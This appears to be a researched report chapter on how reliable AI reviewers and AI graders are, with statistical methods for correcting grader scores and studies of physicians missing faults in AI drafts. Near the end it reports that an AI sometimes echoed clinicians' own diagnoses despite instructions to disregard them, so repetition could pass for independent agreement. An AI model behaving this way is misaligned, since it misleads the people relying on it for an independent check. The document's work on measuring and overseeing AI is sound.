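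To keep a single model's bias from deciding the result, reviewers can use graders from several companies and take the majority verdict, as Yang and colleagues did.

### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Research papers are a demanding test for an AI reviewer because most have no answer key. In a study published in May 2026, Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI reviewers, which could read the supplementary files and code and search the web. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was on a scale from 0 to 2, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

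| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong about twice as often as the best human, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human is statistically significant.

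The significance scores may favour the AI reviewers. Each could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine, so the AI reviewers had good reason to leave out small points. Kim and colleagues, however, regard the limit as a handicap for the AI reviewers. Judgements of significance are also less reliable than judgements of correctness. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its significance 60% of the time and on its correctness 86% of the time.

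The scientists' most common complaint was that the AI reviewers lacked knowledge of what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis, but CERN normally keeps those details internal. A more basic error was reporting that something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 claimed that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the paper described a procedure for doing so. The AI reviewers did check the computer code against the text, which one scientist admitted to rarely doing because it takes so long.

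Wu's study used 20 of Wu's own past submissions, all in computer architecture. Ten AI reviewers with different specialities read each paper and made 94 comments on average. They caught 96% of the concerns that human reviewers considered major, 86% of the moderate ones and 41% of the minor ones. Claude Opus 4.7 both wrote the comments and judged whether they matched the human reviewers' concerns, so bias in its grading could account for some of this coverage.

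Wu's coverage is much higher than in the *Nature* study, where three AI reviewers together matched 46% of the human criticisms. The number of comments and Wu's generous threshold probably explain much of the difference. Going from four AI reviewers to ten raised Wu's average coverage from 72% to 85%, but also increased the comments per paper from 38 to 94. Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect with a newer model, GPT-5.4. It matched 27% of the best human criticisms when it could make five of its own, and 42% when it could make 15.

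About 29 of the 94 comments on each of Wu's papers matched nothing a human had raised. Wu calls these false alarms, although a comment can be correct even if no human made it. In the *Nature* study, 82% of the AI criticisms without a human counterpart were correct, and 48% were also highly significant and well supported. If the same rates held for Wu's papers, about 24 of the 29 extra comments would be correct and about 14 would be worth the author's time. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that about 40% of the extra issues ChatGPT raised in software were meaningful, a comparable share.

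An author still has to find those 14. To help, Wu's tool groups similar comments and ranks the groups by how many reviewers agreed and how serious they thought the problem was. The top ten groups contained 56% of the human concerns that the AI had caught, compared with 28% for ten groups chosen at random. The AI reviewers' overall verdicts were less useful, because their average recommendation was negative for 19 of the 20 papers, including all but one of the papers that conferences had accepted.

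### Automated code review in use

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code in a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before the change goes in. Many teams now also run an AI reviewer on these requests. Like a grader with no reference answer, it reads the change and comments on anything that looks wrong.

Two rates describe such a reviewer. *Precision* is the share of its comments that are right, and *recall* is another name for sensitivity. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain why OpenAI gave up some recall to get better precision. Programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time, so a comment should only appear if this sum is positive:

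P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take 60 minutes to deal with later, checking a review comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 through distraction and lost trust. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves an average of 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. With a 20% chance, the average is 12 − 5 − 8 = −1, so the reviewer should not post it. A correct comment about a typo that saves 2 minutes still loses 3 overall, because checking it takes 5.

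In everyday use, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. Neither figure measures the reviewer's precision, because programmers may ignore a correct comment or make a pointless change that is quicker than arguing, and many people never react.

Anthropic's figures for its own reviewer look even better. According to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. But that 1% leaves out wrong findings that engineers skipped without marking. Both companies also sell the reviewers they are measuring.

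Independent figures vary widely. Cynthia and colleagues found that people had acted on 37,512 of 53,086 AI comments (71%) in public Python projects. When developers discussed the comments they had left unresolved, the main reasons were that the suggestion was wrong or the code was intentional. Google's AutoCommenter, which checks code against the company's written best practices, has a rate of about 40%, according to *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026). Some of the variation may come from how teams use the "resolve" button. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that closing a discussion is not the same as fixing the fault.

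None of these figures shows how many bugs the reviewers missed. To find out, Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 past changes to open-source software in which people had confirmed a bug, and had AI reviewers read each change without telling them it contained a bug. The best reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from earlier in 2026, did so in 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught at the time, and 64.2% of those discovered only after the change was merged. The second figure is more impressive because the original review had missed those bugs.

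The reviewers did worst when the evidence lay outside the changed lines. On a large company's private code, their results were up to 25.5% lower. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the change itself, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of programmers blamed wrong AI comments on missing knowledge of the project, and 28% blamed code or documents outside the pull request.

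Yang and colleagues did not measure precision. Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and they did not check whether the comments that didn't identify the known bug were correct. Pereira and colleagues tested Google's Gemini Code Assist on 174 changes and rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that judged the tool only by its comments would have thought it a good reviewer, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

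The best systems in that test found about a third of the bugs, less than half the share that Opus 5 found. These systems used older models, and the simpler ones had access to little beyond the code change, while Yang and colleagues' reviewers could search the whole project and run the code. Trębacz and colleagues found that this kind of access helped reviewers catch more bugs and raise fewer false alarms. The two tests also used different bugs, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

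The reviewer is often the same model that wrote the code. At OpenAI, programmers changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, the company's coding assistant, and after 53% of its comments on human-written ones. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that bugs in AI-written code may be harder to verify. The reviewer may also share the writer's blind spots, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

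## How far can an AI grader's scores be trusted?

An organisation can test an AI grader by having people judge some of the same outputs and comparing the verdicts. Close agreement is a reason to trust the grader only on outputs like the ones people judged. The most common measure of agreement, a simple percentage, makes most graders look better than they are.

### Agreement and chance

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested language models on questions about South Korean fire-safety law. People had put these questions to the National Fire Agency, so each came with an official answer. GPT-4o, acting as the grader, compared each model's answer with the official one and marked it correct or incorrect. Two of the researchers then marked GPT-4o's own answers in the same way:

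| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The grader and the people agreed on 88.3% of the answers (61.2% + 27.1%). This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that accepted every answer without reading it would have agreed with the people 72% of the time. At a clinic where 3% of drafts are faulty, the same program would reach 97% agreement.

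*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. If the grader had accepted 62.1% of the answers at random, and the people 72.0%, both would have accepted 0.621 × 0.720 = 44.7% of them and both would have rejected 0.379 × 0.280 = 10.6%. They would have agreed on 55.3% without any skill. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the grader actually filled:

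kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.74

The program that accepts everything scores 0. On a widely used scale, scores from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement, but it is more useful to compare a score with how well people agree with each other, which was 0.88 for the two researchers.

Some studies report a correlation instead, which can hide a consistent bias. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that always scores answers 0.3 points lower than people do. Its correlation with the human scores could be 0.95, because it puts the answers in nearly the same order, but its kappa would be only 0.45. The study compared 54 graders with human experts on 1,994 answers. Thirty-six of the graders reached a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those also agreed with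 the experts about as well as, or better than, the experts agreed with one another (an average kappa of 0.80).

One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common correct answers are, even if the grader's behaviour stays the same. If 97% of the fire-safety answers had been correct, and the grader had still accepted the same proportion of correct answers and the same proportion of incorrect ones, its kappa would have been about 0.25 instead of 0.74.

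Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the errors. This grader wrongly rejected twelve times as many answers as it wrongly accepted. Chae and colleagues found that the wrong rejections happened mostly when the official answer was short and the model's answer added details that the official one lacked. The grader did well at detecting faults, catching 96.8% of the incorrect answers, but it also rejected 15% of the correct ones. If the 0.9% and the 10.8% in the table were swapped, kappa would still be 0.74, but the grader would miss more than a quarter of the incorrect answers. Readers can see this difference when a study publishes all four numbers.

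### Correcting the grader's score

The grader marked 62.1% of GPT-4o's answers as correct, while the people marked 72.0% as correct. The Rogan-Gladen formula, which dates from 1978, corrects this kind of error. It also recovered the clinic's true fault rate from the share of drafts its reviewer had flagged. Here, sensitivity refers to correct answers rather than faults, so it is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, 61.2 / 72.0 = 0.85. Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, 27.1 / 28.0 = 0.968.

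true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.589 / 0.818 = 0.72

The top line removes the incorrect answers that the grader accepted, and the bottom line scales up the rest to make up for the correct answers that the grader rejected.

The result here had to be 72.0%, because both rates came from the table that the formula was correcting. The formula is useful for new answers that nobody has labelled. If the grader accepts 55% of next month's answers, the corrected estimate is 63%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this approach, with a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both rates.

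That uncertainty can be large. Kim and colleagues, in their study of AI reviewers for *Nature* papers, used a grader to decide whether two criticisms made the same point. They measured its error rates on 164 labelled pairs and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. The specificity, also 0.968, was based on three errors in 94 pairs. If such a grader called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected share would be about 2%, but with two more errors among the 94 it would be below zero. Kim and colleagues' confidence intervals account for this uncertainty, but they assume that the grader's error rates are the same across all the pairs.

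The correction fails when a grader finds no faults, because scaling up zero still gives zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader for AI agents that carry out transactions over several turns of conversation. The grader detected only about a fifth of the known fault patterns, and it reported a fault rate of 0% in the main batch. If the grader misses a whole type of fault, the batch could contain hundreds of cases that only human labels would reveal.

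Even a successful correction applies only to the overall score. It shows that about 72% of the answers are correct, but not which ones. People judged more than a quarter of the answers that the grader rejected to be correct, and the correction leaves those answers rejected.

### Adding a random sample of human labels

In a second remedy, the organisation has the grader score every output and has people label a random sample. It then adds the average difference between the two sets of scores on that sample (human minus grader) to the grader's overall average. This method does not require knowing the grader's sensitivity or specificity.

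Suppose a company has 10,000 answers like those in the fire-safety study and people label 400 of them. They would accept about 43 that the grader rejected and reject about 4 that it accepted. That means people would accept about 39 more of the 400 answers than the grader did, a difference of 9.8 percentage points. If the grader accepts 62.1% of all 10,000 answers, adding this difference gives an estimate that people would accept 71.9%.

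The company could also ignore the grader and estimate how many answers are correct from the 400 labels alone. That estimate would be just as unbiased but less precise. Its standard error, or typical error from chance in sampling, is about 2.2 points, compared with 1.7 when the grader's scores are used too. Using the scores improves precision because the labels are then needed only to estimate how far the grader's score is off, and the difference is zero for 88% of the answers.

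Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples it is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. They also describe a tuned version. It starts from the share of labelled answers that people accepted, then adjusts for the luck of the sample. If the grader accepted more of the full batch than of the sample, the estimate goes up by a fraction of that difference, and a more reliable grader earns a larger fraction. For the fire-safety grader the best fraction is about two-thirds. Their formulas give these results for the example:

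| Method, with 400 human labels | Standard error | Labels needed for the same precision without a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.2 points | 400 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 2.0 points | about 490 |
| Grader plus average difference | 1.7 points | about 690 |
| Tuned version | 1.5 points | about 890 |

So a fairly good grader roughly doubles the value of the labels, but it does not replace them.

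In May 2026, Jane Paik Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turned this around and asked how many human reviews an organisation needs for a given precision. She objects to the usual practice, in which researchers check a grader against a convenient set of expert ratings, declare it good enough, and throw the ratings away. In her design, the human ratings remain the thing to be estimated and the grader only helps fill in the missing ones. For a simple random sample, her result can be written as

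1 / n* = ρ² / N + (1 − ρ²) / n

Here n* is the number of human reviews needed without a grader, N is the number of outputs the grader scores, and n is the number that people must also review. The quantity ρ² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and the ratings predicted from the grader's. It is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one.

In Kim's main example, a study needs the precision of 200 human reviews and ρ² is 0.7. If the grader scores 2,000 outputs, people need to review only 65 of them. Having the grader score more outputs barely helps, because the number of human reviews can never fall below 200 × (1 − ρ²), which is 60. For the fire-safety grader, ρ² is about 0.57, so the minimum would be about 85.

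Guessing ρ² from a small pilot is risky. If the study plans for 0.7 and the true value is 0.4, its 65 reviews will be as informative as about 106 reviews, not the 200 expected, and nobody will notice unless they recalculate. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low ρ².

Reviewers can also concentrate on the outputs where the grader is weak. Kim's example has two groups of 500 outputs, with a ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The design with the fewest human reviews needs 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. Even when ρ² is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, this approach needs at most 13% fewer reviews than sampling both groups at the same rate.

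All these designs require the organisation to select the outputs people label at random, with probabilities it sets in advance. If a clinic's staff label only the drafts that look odd, they will measure the grader's error on odd drafts, and using that error to correct the score for all drafts could make the score less accurate.

### Validation on one set of answers may not hold for another

Chae and colleagues checked their grader against people only on GPT-4o's answers, but they also used it to score four other models. Suppose another model is right 72% of the time, as GPT-4o is, but writes longer answers, and the grader accepts only 70% of its correct ones. The grader would accept about 51% of that model's answers, 11 points fewer than for GPT-4o. Correcting both scores with the grader's error rates on GPT-4o's answers would widen the gap to 13 points, even though the two models are equally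 accurate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same problem in real data. Fiedler measures a grader by the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a grader that does no better than chance. For the fire-safety grader it is 0.82. On a set of biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. When Fiedler applied the same sensitivity and specificity to two models' biology answers, a corrected comparison ranked the better model lower with high confidence. The graders were more consistent on maths questions. Fiedler recommends labelling some answers from every model in the comparison, which removes much of the saving expected from the correction.

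How far a grader can be trusted may depend even more on who wrote the answers. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini marked solutions to German law exam problems on a 100-point scale. Human reviewers marked 45 of the solutions without knowing who wrote them, and the person who set each problem also marked them. The researchers then tested whether the grader could stand in for one of the human reviewers. In one version of this substitution test, the grader beats a reviewer if its marks are at least as close to the problem-setter's as the reviewer's are, with a small allowance in the grader's favour. It passes if it matches or beats at least half of the reviewers.

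The grader matched or beat three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, but none on AI-written ones. Each reviewer marked only 7 to 21 solutions, while the test's designers recommend 50 to 100. The 95% confidence interval for the grader's 60% success rate on human-written solutions runs from 15% to 95%, so its pass there is weak evidence. The drop on AI-written solutions is more convincing because it occurred with all six graders the researchers tried. It is also relevant to most organisations, which want a grader for AI-written answers.

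The six graders ranked the 12 AI systems in nearly the same order. That makes the ranking less likely to depend on one grader's quirks, but graders that share a bias would also agree.

A grader's reliability can also depend on the question. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. GPT-5.4 and three people scored its answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2 for groundedness (whether the policy documents support the answer) and correctness (whether it is accurate). *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) asked models to help with research misconduct, such as fabricating data, and used GPT-5.5 to judge whether each response refused or complied. Three people checked 1,000 of the responses.

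| Study | What the grader judged | Kappa, grader and people | Kappa, pairs of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farinas and colleagues | Correctness | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Farinas and colleagues | Groundedness | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Meguimtsop and colleagues | Refusal or compliance | 0.86 | 0.85 to 0.89 |

The chatbot figures use a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, so they are not strictly comparable with the last row, but the gap is wide. The grader did about as well as a person at judging whether a model refused a request, which is usually plain from the text. But a grader can do poorly even on questions that people find clear. The three people agreed closely with one another on groundedness, and the grader did not agree closely with them.

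The low figure for correctness also depended on which version of the chatbot was used. The university ran a compressed copy of a small model. When Farinas and colleagues scored answers from an uncompressed copy, kappa for correctness rose from 0.14 to 0.46, and the number of exact matches rose from 18 of 43 to 30. The two versions also differed in other ways, including the software around the model, so compression may not be the cause. Farinas and colleagues think the grader agrees better with people when the answers are better. If so, it is least reliable when answers are poor, which is when an organisation most needs it. People rated the compressed version clearly lower on correctness, but the grader's scores fell much less. A university that relied on the grader to decide whether the cheaper, compressed version was good enough would have missed most of the difference.

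An AI grader's average score can be close to people's even when they disagree on individual outputs, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The grader's mean score for groundedness was 1.67 and the people's was 1.63, even though kappa was only 0.40. In the German study, the grader's average mark was within 0.01 points of the reviewers', but their marks on a typical solution were 10.8 points apart. A grader like this might be good enough for release review, where the company wants to know how a version performs overall, but still be a poor choice for deciding which individual outputs to send.

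One response is to predict when a grader will go wrong. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to estimate whether each of ten graders would come close to a human score, based on features such as a text's length and complexity. Their system picks the most promising graders for each text and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. Its scores matched human rankings better than any single grader or fixed panel. But the system learns from human labels, so people would need to label some examples of any new kind of text.

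Adding a second AI grader without collecting new human labels is a weaker safeguard. Meguimtsop and colleagues' two graders agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.94 across all the responses, but with people at only about 0.86 on the sample. The two graders probably made some of the same mistakes, which comparing their scores would not reveal.

### What "correct" means when experts disagree

All these calculations treat the human label as the truth, which is hard to defend for German law exams. The highest and lowest marks from a solution's three reviewers differed by 23.9 points out of 100 on average. Nagl and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Hufeld, in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an exam were 6.5 points apart on average. The pass mark is 4, so the choice of grader could decide whether some students pass.

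If experts disagree because marking is hard and people are inconsistent, averaging the marks of more experts will help. Nagl and colleagues compared their grader with the average of three reviewers, which is much more stable than one person's mark. A grader should not have to agree with one expert more closely than other experts do.

Averaging works badly if the experts apply different standards. At the clinic, one reviewer counted 3% of the drafts as faulty, while her colleague, who also required advice on when to seek urgent help, counted 8%. If each labels half of a random sample, the corrected fault rate will be about 5.5%, which neither of them accepts. If only one of them labels the sample, the corrected rate will reflect that reviewer's standard, and its small standard error does not measure whether that standard is right.

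Kim acknowledges this limit. In setting her sample sizes, she assumes that disagreement between raters is noise around a well-defined quality, and she notes that treating human judgement as the gold standard is a practical choice in many clinical settings. Chae and colleagues avoided the problem by counting an answer as correct if it was consistent with the Fire Agency's official one, so two researchers without special legal expertise could label reliably. That method suits rules that a single agency interprets, but it would not help with a question on which two courts disagree.

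Where no authority exists, an organisation can have two people label the same sample independently before it tests any grader. If they often disagree, it has to settle the standard first, since no grader can match both of them. The disagreement may also be confined to some criteria. Kim cites research on empathetic communication in which agreement between experts and AI graders ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a conversation. The clinic might reasonably let a grader check whether a reply says when to seek urgent help, and leave clinicians to judge whether the wording would frighten the patient.

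## How many faults do human reviewers catch, and what helps them catch more?

At many clinics, a clinician makes the final check of an AI-drafted reply before it reaches the patient. In an experiment that closely resembled this task, physicians caught about a third of the faulty drafts. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and asked them to edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the replies contained a serious fault: one misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one didn't treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent, and one described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

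At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of these faults, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Only five noticed the problem with the child's reply, and only one corrected all four drafts. The average physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each fault, at least one physician in five must have edited the draft and left the fault in. A clinic that counts every edited draft as checked would therefore overestimate how well its review works.

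If the clinic's reviewer also had a sensitivity of one third, she would miss 200 of the 300 faulty drafts among 10,000. The escape rate would be 2%, compared with 1.2% at the 60% sensitivity assumed earlier. She might not notice the difference. In the survey after the experiment, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed its drafts were safe to use.

The experiment shows how many faults the physicians missed as reviewers, but not how many of those they would have avoided by writing the replies themselves, because it had no group that worked without AI. A physician who overlooked the signs of a clot in the draft might also have overlooked them in the patient's message.

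### Following wrong advice, and missing what nobody flagged

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that it leads to. In a *commission error*, a person follows wrong advice, as when a doctor approves the 80 mg dose of enoxaparin for the patient who has lost weight. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a tool that normally warns about dangerous drug combinations misses one and the doctor doesn't look for it.

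*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of commission errors among 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

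*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment, and 18.3 points on the single most likely diagnosis. These averages cover all six patients, but only three came with wrong advice. If those three account for the whole loss, physicians lost an average of about 28 points on them. Physicians could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

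The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, though, and had no group working without AI. Some of the 14 points may be help that the second group didn't get, so the trial can't show that wrong advice is worse than none. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, which found that faulty decision support increased the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%. At that rate, a doctor who errs in 20 cases out of 100 when working alone would err in about 25 with faulty support.

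Dratsch and colleagues had earlier found similar results in radiology. They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of this research by Sánchez (2026), notes that the radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists did significantly worse, according to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies.

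Omission errors are harder to study because researchers have to count what people did not look for. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer, but that evidence comes from small or non-randomised studies. MASAI, a large Swedish breast screening trial, is more reassuring. It compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard reading by two radiologists in 105,934 women. If radiologists had stopped looking carefully at images that the AI considered normal, more cancers should have appeared between screening rounds. Instead, there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference that chance could explain. Screening also found more cancers with AI support (6.4 per 1,000 compared with 5.0), and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

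The trial measured the combined results of radiologists and software, so it doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists corrected. They might have missed most of them, and the patients would still have done better overall because the AI found cancers that people had overlooked.

### Why the rates range from 7% to 67%

Physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed two thirds of the faults, but some studies report much lower rates of automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task two weeks later while seeing an AI's estimates. The researchers found automation bias in about 7% of these AI-supported assessments, and reviews of other medical fields had found 6% to 11%.

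Most of the difference comes from what the studies count and what they divide it by:

| Study | What counts as a failure | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | A physician sends a faulty draft with the fault still in it | Faulty drafts only | 67% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | An expert who was right alone switches to a wrong answer after wrong advice | All AI-supported assessments | 7% |

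The 20 physicians in Biro and colleagues' study read a total of 360 drafts, 80 of them faulty, and missed about 53 of the faulty ones, or 67%. Dividing those 53 misses by all 360 drafts, as in the pathology study, lowers the rate to 15%, even though the physicians caught no more faults.

How common the faults are also matters. In the portal experiment, 22% of the drafts were faulty. At a clinic where 3% are faulty, physicians who miss two thirds of the faulty drafts would let through faulty drafts amounting to 2% of the total. A manager could truthfully report that 98% of the drafts raised no problem, even though the physicians had missed most of the faults.

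The pathology study also uses a stricter definition. A case counts only if the expert was right without the AI, the AI was wrong, and the expert then gave up the right answer. The published 7% is a share of all 560 assessments made with AI support, or about 39 cases. Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI was wrong in 80 assessments where the expert had been right without it. The experts would then have given up the right answer in 39 of those 80, or 49%, which would be close to the rates in the planted-fault experiments.

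An average improvement can hide cases where AI assistance turns a right answer into a wrong one. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases both with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 91.7% with AI and 83.2% without it, a difference of about 447 correct answers over 5,264 pairs of diagnoses. The AI could have corrected 500 wrong diagnoses and spoiled 53 right ones, or corrected 900 and spoiled 453. Both would give the same average, but a safety reviewer would want to know how many right diagnoses were spoiled.

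The remaining difference may come from how hard the advice is to verify. A pathologist can look at the image again and count cells, but a physician reading a polite, accurate letter about a stomach bug has to think of a different illness that the letter never mentions. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that automation bias depends partly on how complex the output is to check. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because at least 13 of the 20 physicians also missed the misspelled medicine, which was visible on the screen.

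### Why reviewers miss rare faults more often

A reviewer who reads 40 drafts a day will see about one faulty draft a day if 3% are faulty, but only one every 25 working days if 0.1% are. In between, she reads about a thousand sound drafts, and each gives her a little more reason to expect the next to be sound.

Biro and colleagues suspect that something like this happened within a single session. They argue that complacency grows as a system becomes more reliable, so the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant about the other four. Their experiment can't confirm this, because every physician saw the same proportion of faulty drafts. The experiments that Epping and colleagues reanalysed provide better evidence, because students sorting white blood cells missed more cancerous cells when those were rarer.

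Reviewers may therefore do worse at work than in experiments. In the portal study, 22% of the drafts were faulty, as were half of the recommendations for the second group in the Pakistani trial. Few organisations would keep using a tool that was wrong so often.

An organisation still has reason to prefer a better model, because it reduces the number of faults that reach patients, though by less than the organisation would expect from the fault rate alone. In the clinic example, when the share of faulty drafts fell from 3% to 1%, the reviewer became worse at spotting faults but still missed fewer than half as many as before.

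### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One obvious remedy is to have reviewers form their own opinion before they read the draft. The clinician could write "possible clot, needs to be seen today" before opening the draft about the swollen calf. If the draft merely told the patient to keep the leg raised, it would then conflict with her own assessment.

Researchers measure how far people move towards advice with the *weight of advice*:

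weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI estimates 60% and she settles on 50%, she has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, so the weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. In earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, while general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI moved 54%. In their own experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

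Moving halfway isn't necessarily a mistake. If the true figure in the example is 50%, both estimates were wrong by ten points and the compromise is exactly right, but if it is 40%, the compromise replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. A reviewer who has formed a first opinion can compare it with the AI's answer, but the comparison doesn't show which is right. All of Rosbach and colleagues' experts had made an independent estimate two weeks earlier, and some still gave up correct answers.

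Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They built a version of GPT-4 that analyses a case, compares its conclusions with the clinician's and criticises both. Of the 70 clinicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 answered first and then received the AI's second opinion. The first group scored 85%, and the second had a final score of 82%. The difference of 3.0 points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points.

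On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most, clinicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 points higher than those who decided first. The researchers had not planted any errors, and the AI alone scored 87%, compared with 75% for clinicians using ordinary reference sources. When advice is that good, people benefit from following it closely. The trial shows that deciding first can reduce accuracy when the AI is usually right. Testing whether it helps more than it hurts when the AI is wrong would require a trial with planted errors in both orders.

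In the second-opinion group, clinicians' answers on the diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis, stayed level in 83 and got worse in 12, or 8%. On average, they scored 14.9 points higher on these parts than they had with their first answers. Some of that gain may have come from looking at the case a second time, because no group revised its answers without AI.

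The AI also often repeated the clinicians' answers in the second-opinion group, where clinicians pasted in their own diagnoses along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's first diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time in this group, compared with 3% in the group where the AI went first. The model sometimes did this despite instructions to disregard the clinician's answer. A clinician who asks an AI to check her diagnosis may therefore mistake repetition for independent agreement. She can guard against this by getting the AI's answer before showing it hers, then comparing the two.

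### Warnings about which answers to doubt

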